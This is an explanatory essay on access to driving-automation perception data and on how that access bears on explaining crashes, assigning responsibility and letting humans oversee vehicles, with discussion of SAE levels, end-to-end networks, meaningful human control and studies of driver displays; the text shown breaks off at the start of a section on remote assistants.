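# Access to machine perception data in driving automation: explaining, overseeing and answering for what the vehicle did

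## What the vehicle perceives, what can be kept of it, and who holds it

A driving automation system is the hardware and software that does part or all of a vehicle's steering, braking and accelerating over a sustained period. It uses two kinds of perception data. Raw sensor data come from the cameras, radar, microphones and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). The software uses these to compute perception outputs, such as that a cyclist is eighteen metres ahead, moving at walking pace and probably about to turn left. If the vehicle hits somebody or brakes hard on an empty road, the perception data are usually the best record of what it was reacting to. A common argument is therefore that explanation, accountability and human oversight all depend on who can access these data.

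*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as a piece of information that gives a reason, or part of one, for an event in a form its audience can understand. Explainability is a system's ability to support such explanations. Accountability means that somebody can establish whether a decision met the applicable standards and hold someone responsible if it did not. Human oversight is the loosest of these terms. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, but does not define it. On the road, it has to mean at least that a person can follow what the system is doing and correct or stop it in time.

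Omeiza and colleagues borrow a test case from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology. An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. A record of what the vehicle observed, and of the road rules and signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause. How much such a record could contain depends on the kind of driving system and how its engineers built the software.

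### Driver assistance and automated driving

The usual classification comes from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels. A Level 0 car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency, but it has no sustained automation. Level 1 systems control steering or speed and Level 2 systems control both, but the driver must supervise all the time. A Level 3 system does all the driving under set conditions, with a person ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such person but still works only under set conditions, as with a driverless taxi confined to one city. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere.

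The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems at Level 2 and below are driver assistance, while those at Level 3 and above are automated driving systems (ADS). PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the general public, reproduces SAE's wording that "you are driving" when a Level 2 feature is engaged, even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel.

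Two details of the scheme cause trouble after a crash. The level belongs to the feature engaged at the time, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 ten minutes later, and an investigator has to find out which feature was on. The level also describes the role the design assigns to the human, whatever the human actually does, so somebody who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

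In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted mode crashed in China's Jiangxi Province after failing to detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Three members of a family died, and the official report named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for catching what the software misses. In August 2026, China's industry ministry issued separate mandatory standards for Level 2 and for Levels 3 and 4, to take effect in January and July 2027. Carmakers will bear some of the legal responsibility at the higher levels.

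SAE's 2021 revision also added two roles for people outside the car, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the vehicle or answers its queries while it drives itself. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes. Neither can see the road directly, so both rely on what the car transmits.

### One pedestrian, from pixels to brakes

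Fernández Llorca and colleagues divide the software into localisation, perception (which for them includes prediction), planning and control layers, with a further layer that manages the system and logs its data. If Molly steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, firm braking at 6 metres per second squared stops the car in about 16 metres. The system therefore has roughly one second to start braking if the car is to stop before reaching her.

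A camera produces frames, grids of colour values in which Molly is a small patch of pixels. The lidar produces points, each with a position in three-dimensional space, and some of them lie on her coat. Anyone can watch the video, and a person with the right viewer can pick out a human shape among the points and measure how far away it was. Companies disagree about which sensors a car needs. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, opens with the need for several types, whereas Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* describes a system that uses cameras, navigation maps and the car's own motion. Without lidar or radar, the raw data contain no direct measurement of the distance to Molly, so someone has to estimate it from the images afterwards. The volume of raw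 data limits what a vehicle can keep. Krontiris, Grammenou and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, cite estimates of 1.4 to 19 terabytes an hour.

Localisation places the car on a digital map. A person can read from its output where the car was, down to the lane, and whether the map showed a pedestrian crossing there.

Detection and classification turn the patch of pixels and the cluster of points into an entry with a box around Molly, the label "pedestrian" and usually a confidence score. This entry is the easiest part of the chain to read. It shows whether the software registered her, as what, and when. If the first box appears at 30 metres, the car had its spare second; if it appears at 16 metres, the second was gone before planning began. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that detection typically outputs only a box and a class label and drops the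 context of the scene. The entry therefore omits that Molly was running after a ball, which is visible in the video.

Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a speed and a heading. This gives a reader a short history of how the software tracked Molly, including any moment when it lost her or changed her label. Prediction extends that history into the future, often as several possible paths with a probability for each, such as a 70 per cent chance that she stops at the kerb and a 30 per cent chance that she walks on. A reader can learn these predictions only if they were stored, because video shows only what Molly did.

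The planner then compares possible manoeuvres and picks one, producing a path and a speed for the next few seconds. A person can read the choice easily, but the reasons for it are harder to read. The control stage comes last and turns the plan into commands to the brakes and the steering. These commands are plain numbers, similar to the data long kept by event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed and braking around a crash. They can establish that the car braked late, but not why.

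If every stage is recorded, an investigator can work backwards to find which one failed. A missing box means that detection failed, a box with a wrong predicted path points to prediction, and a correct predicted path with no braking points to the planner. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* credits modular software, in which separate components pass defined results to one another, with making errors traceable in this way.

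### When there is no list in the middle

Much of the industry has been moving away from that design. An end-to-end neural network turns sensor data into a driving path or commands, and training adjusts everything in between at once according to how good the driving was. The intermediate data are long strings of numbers, called embeddings or latent vectors. Their format comes out of the training, and no engineer reserved a place in them for "pedestrian". *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a research network that compresses the images from all cameras into a small set of learned "scene tokens" without imposing any particular geometry on them. A recorder could store the tokens, but a person who opened the file would find nothing recognizable as Molly.

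The engineers do this because a list that humans design leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list the variables that make a good driver. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes in the same article that the company's older modular software was much easier to debug, but Tesla abandoned it because writing human values into code proved too hard.

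Waymo's cars on the road in 2026 produce a readable list of objects, but the list is only a partial account of what a driving decision rested on. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that still outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, and a separate onboard layer that checks the paths the model proposes. *ML at Waymo*, a set of slides by Tsui (2026), the head of Waymo's machine-learning platform, shows the sensor-fusion part outputting both objects and embeddings, while a vision-language model contributes semantics, rationales and text. The list is partial because the embeddings also feed the part that decides how to drive. Based on an earlier Waymo research paper, Understanding AI suspects that even the "objects" are largely learned vectors.

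Tesla describes a single network in which training corrections run from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Teslarati reports that Tesla has also built tools to make the network interpretable, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions within milliseconds. Outsiders benefit from these tools only if Tesla shares the results.

The companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate the contrast. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), for example, reports a warning from Waymo's software chief about the risks of single end-to-end systems, which Waymo's competitors use. "End-to-end" strictly names a training method, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer, and a network with distinct modules can still be trained that way. Researchers are working on designs that combine the two approaches. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys "modular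 end-to-end" designs, which keep intermediate representations to regain some interpretability. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) compress the camera images into tokens but have the network give each candidate path readable scores for safety and other criteria. The next version of Autoware, an open-source driving stack, will also be a hybrid, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

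Researchers can also look for meaning in the latent numbers after the fact. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracts concepts that humans can understand from end-to-end models and links them to the paths the models produce. These paths often depend on learned correlations that need not reflect any real cause. Finding these correlations is useful, but it takes research because they can't be read directly from a log.

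A readable list of detected objects can also mislead. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) fitted a real car with a network that displays the concepts behind a learned planner's decisions. Tomov (2026) describes one of the tests in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, written for the robotaxi developer Motional, where he works on the project. The car detected a cyclist and stopped, but the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and a backup safety system had applied the brakes. An object list would show a cyclist and then braking, which would look right. This was one experimental planner with known gaps, and the account is the developer's own, but it illustrates the difference between detecting an object and basing the driving on it.

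### Who wants the data, and who has it

Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, sort the people who need explanations into end users, developers and technicians, and a group of regulators, auditors, crash investigators and insurers. Police, remote staff and researchers are missing from their list, and the pedestrian figures there as somebody who exchanges signals with the vehicle, when she may later be the one with a claim against its maker. A fuller list, by what each party is likely to want:

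- The driver of a car with driver assistance, and remote staff, need to know what the system has registered while there is still time to act on it.
- A passenger may want to know why the car has just stopped.
- The owner wants to know whether the car is faulty, and perhaps to show that somebody else was at fault.
- The victim or her family, the insurers on both sides, the police and the crash investigator all want the same few seconds around the collision.
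- The regulator and the independent researcher want records from many vehicles, including the near misses that nobody reported.

Most people who need to explain, oversee or answer for what the vehicle did start with none of its data. Krontiris and colleagues describe the normal arrangement, in which the vehicle acquires and processes sensor data and exterior video on board and, under some conditions, sends part of them elsewhere to train the software. The data holder, the party that controls access to the stored data, is usually the manufacturer or, for a robotaxi, the fleet operator. Insurers and service providers may hold some as well, for instance under contracts that price a policy by how the customer drives. Even when a car is privately owned, the manufacturer decided what it records, in which format, and what it uploads.

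Data holders also routinely analyze these records. Waymo runs a model called the Critic over its driving logs to flag poor driving, and trains on improved versions of those events. Tesla can draw on the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Elluswamy. So after a collision, the company whose software is in question probably has both the data and the best tools for interpreting it. The records also include data about Molly. Krontiris and colleagues count pedestrians among the people whose personal data the vehicle processes, and note that pedestrians are not always aware of this.

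## Deciding whether access is needed: the argument and its limits

The data holder usually has both the recordings and the best tools for reading them, so it could do all the explaining itself. Anyone who wants other people to have access needs to show why this is not good enough. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by fourteen experts convened by the European Commission, argues that without an adequate explanation, the people affected cannot contest an automated system's decisions, and that without adequate means of access, human oversight is "severely weakened or hindered". The report's rapporteur, Santoni de Sio, notes in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021) that the experts spoke for themselves and not for the Commission.

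The experts did not lay out their reasoning as premises, but it needs something like these:

1. When a driving automation system hurts someone, somebody owes the people affected an explanation, and somebody may deserve blame or have to pay.
2. Nobody can give that explanation, or share out the blame and the bill fairly, without knowing what caused the harm.
3. The cause often lies in what the system registered and what it did with it, and only the perception data record that.
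4. Anyone who oversees the system while it drives also has to know what it is registering.
5. The data holder has a stake in the answer, so its own account is not enough.

If all five are true, explanation, accountability and oversight depend on somebody other than the data holder being able to read the perception data.

Hardly anyone disputes that somebody owes an explanation. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that people expect a retrospective account when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to work out who was responsible. It is also easy to accept that the data holder has a stake in the answer, but people sometimes infer too much from this. It is a reason to give access to one competent outsider, such as a crash investigator with a duty of confidentiality, but not to publish the files. The other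 premises are more doubtful, and a single crash is enough to show where they hold.

### One crash and four possible causes

In an invented case, a car with driver assistance is doing 50 km/h on an unlit road at eleven at night when a man in a dark coat steps out 40 metres ahead. A petrol station's security camera films the collision. The car holds its speed until its brake lights come on about 8 metres from the man, and it hits him at roughly 35 km/h. The car needs 16 metres to stop, as in Molly's case, so the driver or the system had about 1.7 seconds to start braking and avoid hitting him.

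The footage is good evidence, but it is consistent with at least four explanations. The sensors may not have detected the man. The software may have mistaken him for a shadow in its images. It may have labelled him correctly but planned badly, for instance because it predicted that he would wait for the car to pass. Or the car may have warned the driver, who ignored it. An event data recorder would confirm the speed and might show that the driver, not the car, finally braked, but those facts would also be consistent with all four explanations.

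| Possible cause | Data that would single it out | Who would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors registered nothing | Raw sensor data with no trace of the man; sensor fault logs | The manufacturer or sensor supplier, or the owner if she had neglected a dirty lens |
| The software misclassified him | Raw sensor data in which he is visible, next to an object list that omits or mislabels him | The manufacturer or whoever supplied the perception software |
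| The software detected him and planned badly | An object list with a pedestrian in time, plus the stored predictions and the planned path | The manufacturer, for the planner and for the tests it passed |
| The driver ignored a warning | The time and type of each alert, the driver-facing camera, pedal and steering inputs | The driver, unless the warning came too late to be of use |

No single type of data is enough to fill in this table. If the man is missing from the object list, the sensor may have failed to capture him or the software may have made an error, and somebody has to check the raw images to find out which. But the raw images alone don't show whether the system misclassified him or planned badly. The ignored warning doesn't appear in the perception data, so identifying it requires records of the alerts and the driver, kept on the same clock as the other data.

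The timing of the warning matters because "she ignored a warning" can describe very different situations. If the log shows an alert to watch the road twelve seconds before the crash, and the cabin camera shows her still looking at her phone, she bears considerable responsibility. If it shows only a collision alarm that began when the man stepped out, she had 1.7 seconds to react. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites takeover times of between 2 and 26 seconds for drivers of automated vehicles. A driver who is already watching the road should react faster than most of those times, but not by enough for us to blame her comfortably. Bonnefon and colleagues give almost this case as their example of scapegoating, in which the end user is blamed for a crash that a split-second handover caused.

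Many real cases are also less clear than this one. Causes can combine, as when a dim image makes a wrong label more likely. And without an object list, as in some end-to-end networks, misclassification and bad planning are hard to tell apart. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have had to be different for the vehicle to act differently. An engineer could replay the recording with the man in a light coat, or a metre further from the kerb, and see whether the network brakes. This requires a working copy of the software as well as the recorded data. Perception data are therefore needed, but the premise that they record the cause overstates what they contain.

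The same company may be responsible for all of the first three causes. Which one occurred may not matter much for the injured man's claim, but the engineers can't begin to repair the fault without knowing.

### What a responsible person has to know

Aristotle held that people are responsible for what they do only if they control it and know what they are doing. In 2016 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applied both conditions to self-driving cars. A driver who sees that she is heading for a pedestrian and carries on is responsible for what happens. The user of a fully self-driving car is in effect a passenger, who neither steers nor knows the traffic situation. She may know the general statistics of risk without knowing that a man has just stepped off the kerb.

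Coeckelbergh himself adds that responsibility is always *to* somebody, and that a person can act on it only if the other appears to her as a human being who matters. A driver who has stopped looking at the road has no such relation to the man in the dark coat. Partial automation preserves some of this engagement, though he worries that people who drive only occasionally will lose skill and attention.

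The argument from the knowledge condition concerns what the user knows when she acts, and access to data after a crash can't change that. Recordings can establish what the driver was in a position to notice, which is valuable evidence for or against her, but they can't make her responsible for something she had no way of knowing. People who cite the condition in support of data access sometimes confuse informing the driver with informing an investigator. The condition supports showing information to the person in the car beforehand. The case for giving recordings to an investigator rests on the simpler principle that blame should be based on the facts.

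Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, extends the worry to the manufacturer. He starts with how responsibility is ordinarily assigned. If a candle burns down the house during normal use, the owner is responsible, since everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. An operating manual similarly gives the user control of a machine by specifying how it will behave. Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, learns which kinds are easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

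He gives several reasons why control is lost. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only feed it test patterns and watch the output. Some machines keep learning while in use, so they also make mistakes while in use. And a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do.

This argument applies only partly to the crash on the unlit road. If the lens was dirty or the driver ignored a fair warning, there is no gap, because someone is at fault in the ordinary way. Learning in use is also less of a problem than it was for the rover, at least where a company trains its driving network centrally on recordings and can test each version before cars receive it. The gap remains if a properly tested network misclassified a man as a shadow and nobody can say why. Full access to the data would not close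 it, because the log might show the wrong label to the millisecond and the manufacturer could still truthfully reply that nobody had foreseen the error.

However, access could show that the reply is false. Suppose the company's archive contains forty earlier drives on which the network lost track of a pedestrian in dark clothing for a second or two, without a collision. In that case, the failure was foreseeable and somebody had reason to act. Some apparent responsibility gaps are probably like this, and records from before the crash are more useful for exposing them than the record of the crash itself.

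*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that there is no gap. Its example is a military commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The commander could have left it switched off, so the control condition still holds and blame is possible. If that is right, finding a responsible human doesn't require perception data. But with a car, several parties made a similar choice. The driver switched the feature on, the company released the software and an authority allowed it on the road. Which of them should answer depends on what went wrong, and having had a choice doesn't settle whether they could have known what would follow.

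### Meaningful human control

A more constructive answer came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the phrase into two conditions that designers can work towards, with self-driving cars in mind as well as weapons. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Tracing requires that an outcome can always be followed back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. According to Calvert and colleagues, that person must understand what the system can do and that others may hold her to account for it. She might be the driver, a designer or an employee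 in a control centre. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) adds governments and regulators to the parties who may share responsibility.

Tracking failed on the unlit road because the man in front of the car was a reason to brake, and the car didn't brake in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a real case from 2016, when a driver died after his car's system misclassified a large white truck as part of the sky. Outside video can often establish that tracking failed, but locating the failure takes perception data.

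Tracing needs different evidence because it depends on whether anyone at the manufacturer understood how poorly the system coped with dark clothing on unlit roads, and knew they were responsible for addressing it. Camera frames will not show this, but test reports, release approvals and internal messages might. A regulator who had all the perception data and none of these documents would know how the car failed but not who should have prevented it.

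For oversight during the drive, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person can be present, with a button to press, and still lack the information or the options to make a difference. Calvert and colleagues point to the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which 346 people died. Faulty sensors were feeding a new automatic control system, and the pilots didn't understand the system or know that it was installed. Somebody in that position has to know that the system exists and what it does before its sensor readings can be of use. So the premise about oversight is correct but incomplete. A supervisor needs more than a live view of the perception outputs, and for a driver with a clear windscreen that view may not be the most important thing.

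Bonnefon and colleagues, including Santoni de Sio, also distinguish accountability from culpability and liability. Accountability is a duty to explain what happened and one's own part in it, culpability means being open to blame, and liability means facing legal consequences such as having to compensate the victim. Someone can therefore owe an explanation without deserving blame. The experts ask that the relevant people be able to make sense of the vehicle's actions by reference to choices that at least one human made, but they don't require every action to be traced back to an individual human action.

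They also list what causes each kind of gap. Culpability gaps arise when it is unclear who was responsible, which better data can reduce. Liability gaps come from incomplete laws, loopholes and the misuse of existing rules. Accountability gaps arise when there is no tribunal or other forum where people have to explain themselves. Data alone won't fill liability or accountability gaps.

### Reading the data and altering them

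So far, access has meant reading perception data. An insurer who copies the object list after a journey has no effect on how the car drove. But someone who can change the list during the journey can change what the car does, because in a modular system the planner brakes for what is in the list. If they delete a pedestrian from it, the car may drive straight at that person.

A vehicle needs access to its own perception data to drive autonomously, and would need it even if no human ever looked at the data. This need does not support anyone else's claim to read the data, and advocates of access weaken their case when they list autonomous behaviour alongside explanation and accountability as a reason for access.

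Several parties have legitimate reasons to alter the information the vehicle acts on. A remote assistant who tells a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag overrides a perception output. A map supplier who moves a pedestrian crossing changes what the car expects there, and the manufacturer can change how the vehicle turns pixels into labels with each software update. Each of them may have to answer for the result. An outside instruction to ignore an object would be a fifth possible cause of the crash on the unlit road, and an investigator could miss it unless the vehicle had logged who changed what and when.

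Altering a stored record can't affect a journey that is over, but it can destroy evidence, and the party with the strongest motive to do so is sometimes the one that holds the file. Reading data carries risks to privacy and security too, but it doesn't let a stranger operate the brakes. A sensible scheme would grant permission to read much more widely than permission to write, record who made each change that affects a moving vehicle, and prevent anyone, including the manufacturer, from overwriting the record of a crash.

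### Judging the car by its record

A taxi driver has to pass a test to get a licence, and after that he is judged on his record. Matthias himself remarks that humans invented examinations because they can't look inside one another. Regulators could judge cars the same way, by counting crashes per million kilometres and pulling a dummy across a test track at night, without using the perception data. This works just as well on an end-to-end network, which is an advantage over any method that needs a readable object list.

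This objection is largely right about whether a fleet is safe enough on average, but not about what happened to the man in the dark coat. Matthias considers a statistic like "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" and concludes that it is no useful answer to the question of responsibility, because it doesn't rule out the error that somebody has to answer for.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If a car brakes for the dummy in 300 runs out of 300, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. A fleet that meets 50,000 pedestrians on dark roads in a year could still fail to brake for 500 of them. Perception data from ordinary driving would show many of the near misses that crash statistics leave out.

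We can learn even less from behaviour about the people behind the system. In the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) combined simulator experiments with drivers' accounts of partially automated cars. Behavioural measurements captured parts of tracking in particular interactions. They could not capture tracing, which makes sense because tracing concerns what people understood about the system and their own role in it. Suryana doubts that any measurement will be conclusive, and one of the propositions attached to the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

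### Paying without proof of fault

If the injured man receives his money whatever the cause, he may not care which of the four stories is true. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault. Some liability law also works without proof of fault. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link between the person and the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A compensation scheme might need only the very small part of the data that shows the car hit him and, perhaps, that the automation was on.

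It is not always true that costs can't be divided without knowing the cause, because that depends on what the law makes people prove. Bonnefon and colleagues accept no-fault schemes but insist that insurance, or a manufacturer's promise to pay in advance, should never release anyone from the duty to explain or from blame for avoidable mistakes. A practical reason to agree is that paying one man doesn't correct the software, and other cars with the same version will be driving on unlit roads the next night.

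### Seeing without understanding

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and its social effects, have criticised the belief that seeing inside a system is enough to understand or govern it. A company can disclose so much that the important part is hard to find, and disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it. Both problems can arise with driving data. The raw recordings are enormous, and even a short, readable extract can mislead, as the object list from Motional's test car would have done. In *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022) tried to turn the European experts' recommendations into working tools for engineers, and identified explainability as one of three issues that most urgently needed more detailed guidance.

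This is a strong objection to the claim that access is sufficient but a weak one to the claim that it is necessary, since a person who can't see the data is in no better position to understand them. How much understanding a reader needs also depends on the question. A competent analyst with a properly documented file can find out whether the object list contained a pedestrian two seconds before the impact. It is much harder to find out why the network classified the man as a shadow, and perhaps nobody knows.

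### Which purposes need access

Independent access to perception data is necessary to explain what a particular vehicle did whenever the outside evidence fits more than one cause, and to assign blame fairly. Without the data, an inquiry into the crash on the unlit road would have to largely guess whether the driver or the manufacturer was at fault, or take the manufacturer's word. Remote staff need the data because they have no other view of the road.

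Perception outputs help a driver behind the wheel, but she can see the road herself and may gain more from knowing in advance what her car can't handle. Regulators can compare crash rates without perception data, but they would learn of weaknesses later, after more injuries. The data is least necessary for compensation that doesn't require proof of fault.

Several purposes require more than access to perception data. Tracing a failure to the person who should have prevented it also requires the company's test reports and release decisions. Explaining an end-to-end network usually requires a copy of the software. Accountability also requires that someone have a duty to answer questions and that someone else have the standing to ask them.

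## Showing a human supervisor what the vehicle perceives while it drives

Many cars with driver assistance show an animated road on the dashboard, with outlines of the vehicles around them. A driver, remote driver or remote assistant might use this kind of picture to catch a mistake before it causes a crash. The information each person needs on the screen depends on what else they can see and how many seconds they have to react.

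### The driver behind the wheel

Except in blind spots, a driver already sees the road better than any video feed could show it, but she can't see how the software interprets it. A display can show her the objects the software has detected, the path it plans to take and perhaps how uncertain it is. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, notes that in-car displays sometimes show the perceived scene and the planned path, but not why the car is doing what it does.

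Inside the car, the time she spends looking at the screen matters far more than electronic delay. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres during a one-second glance, and on the unlit road she had only about 1.7 seconds to start braking after the man stepped out. A dashboard picture is therefore of little use once an emergency has begun. It can help a few seconds earlier, if she notices that a cyclist ahead has no outline on the screen, or over several weeks, if she learns that her car tends to lose track of motorcycles at dusk. Projecting the picture onto the windscreen means she doesn't have to glance at the dashboard, but it clutters her view of the road.

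The hardest case is what researchers call a silent failure, in which the system misses a hazard and gives no warning. The display outlines only what the software has detected, so a pedestrian the software misses gets no outline. To catch the error, the driver has to see him herself and notice that the display hasn't marked him. If she misses him too, the display won't alert her. Uncertainty symbols have a similar weakness, because the software assigns confidence scores only to objects it has detected. A general warning that rain is degrading the camera images might help her more.

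A screen that is nearly always right can also do harm. If it has shown every lorry and traffic light correctly for a month, a driver may start checking the screen instead of the road, or check neither. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, warn that high trust might reduce attention and situation awareness (knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next). Suryana goes further in another of the propositions attached to the Delft dissertation on meaningful human control, claiming that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. A calm picture with every car outlined works against that perception.

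### How passengers react to wrong labels

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a car's account of its surroundings is often wrong in *A Transparency Paradox?*. At Oxford, 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each took three simulated rides of about four minutes. A voice told them what was on the road and why the car was acting as it did, for instance that it was stopping because a cyclist had stopped in its lane.

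On one ride the voice used vague words. It called cars and bicycles alike "vehicle" and a traffic light "traffic sign", which concealed any misclassification. On the other two rides it was specific, and so exposed the errors that the researchers had planted, such as calling a car a van or a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had 1 wrong announcement out of 22, and the other had 12 out of 24. After each ride the participants answered questions on seven-point scales, with these average scores:

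| Ride | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific wording, 5% errors | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific wording, 50% errors | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The clearest result is a statistically significant rise in anxiety on the ride with many errors compared with each of the other two. Perceived safety also fell when more errors were exposed. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also led to lower feelings of safety, but the paper's tests showed no significant difference in perceived safety between the vague ride and either specific one. The vague ride also had no defined error rate, so the design can't cleanly separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of accurate perception.

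All of these scores measure participants' feelings, and the participants had no way to take over. The planted errors, such as announcing a pedestrian as a cyclist, never affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions throughout. Taking over would have interrupted a car that was driving properly, so a stronger wish to do so is not evidence of better oversight.

Vague labels may instead make people too comfortable. One participant wrote of the vague ride that general words like "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, and felt less anxious as a result. If the hidden errors had mattered, this comfort would have been misplaced. There is a reasonable case for not telling a robotaxi passenger that the car mistook a van for a bus, since she has no duty to intervene. But a driver who is responsible for supervising the system needs to know about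 such errors, because they may be her only sign that it is performing poorly.

### Trust and correct intervention

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied drivers who could take over and had good reason to. Each of the 48 participants supervised a simulated Level 2 car through six failures that set off no alarm, including one in which a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked vehicle. Twelve drivers saw no extra information. The others, in groups of twelve, saw labelled boxes around the objects the system had detected, its planned path for the next three to five seconds, or both, overlaid on the view ahead. When the system failed, the hazard had no box, or the planned path ran through it.

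Drivers who saw the boxes rated their own situation awareness 0.61 points higher than those who saw nothing extra, on a scale where the average was 5.2. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered awareness compared with the boxes alone, perhaps because the view became too busy. The planned path alone raised trust more than the boxes alone did. It raised trust by about 16 points, and the path and boxes together raised it by 21, on a scale where the average was 46. The extra trust looks a lot like overtrust, because all of these drivers had experienced the same six failures.

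The drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures analysed, or about 85 per cent, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which the displays were associated with higher awareness and higher awareness with more takeovers. This evidence is limited because the drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had reacted, and somebody who has just braked in time will probably remember having been alert. The lack of a significant direct effect doesn't show that displays are useless, because the researchers put their chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display at only 43 per cent.

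The criterion for a successful takeover was also lenient, since a driver only had to turn the wheel by more than 10 degrees or press the brake pedal through more than a tenth of its travel. The simulation then skipped the rest of the event, so it is unknown whether the car would have stopped in time. On average, drivers acted about 1.1 seconds before the expected collision. At 50 km/h that leaves 15 metres, slightly less than the car needs to stop. Darkness cut this margin by about 0.6 seconds, and hazards that were hidden at first cut it by more than a second.

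Some earlier experiments found more benefit from displays. The Oxford paper cites a study by Kunze and colleagues in which an uncertainty signal at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and improved takeovers. Wang and colleagues cite another in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved responses to silent failures. Displays can therefore probably improve interventions in some conditions, but a rise in trust is not evidence that they have done so.

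Other work confirms that trust and awareness do not always rise together. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which showing the planned path raised trust, while colouring objects on the road by type raised awareness and left trust unchanged. A simple uncertainty symbol raised both. Showing where other road users were likely to go increased the driver's mental load. A manufacturer that chooses its display by asking customers how much they trust the car could easily choose one that does not raise drivers' awareness.

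One way to reduce the clutter is to show the driver only what she has missed. *Ozone* (2026) describes a simulator experiment with ten drivers in which software tracked their eyes, estimated what they had noticed, compared this with the actual risks and displayed the hazards they had overlooked. The method suits a driver who is looking the wrong way, but on a real road the car would have to detect a hazard before displaying it, so the method would not help with silent failures.

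The results of any such test also depend on the hazard. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), takeovers differed more between a pedestrian and a crash scene than between drivers with and without another task to do. Steady driving could also hide a high mental load, so a supervisor who looks fine may have little attention to spare.

Training drivers may be more worthwhile than adding another overlay. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe a study in which drivers trained to use an automated system reacted faster in emergencies than untrained drivers and had trust that better matched the system's abilities.

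### The remote assistant

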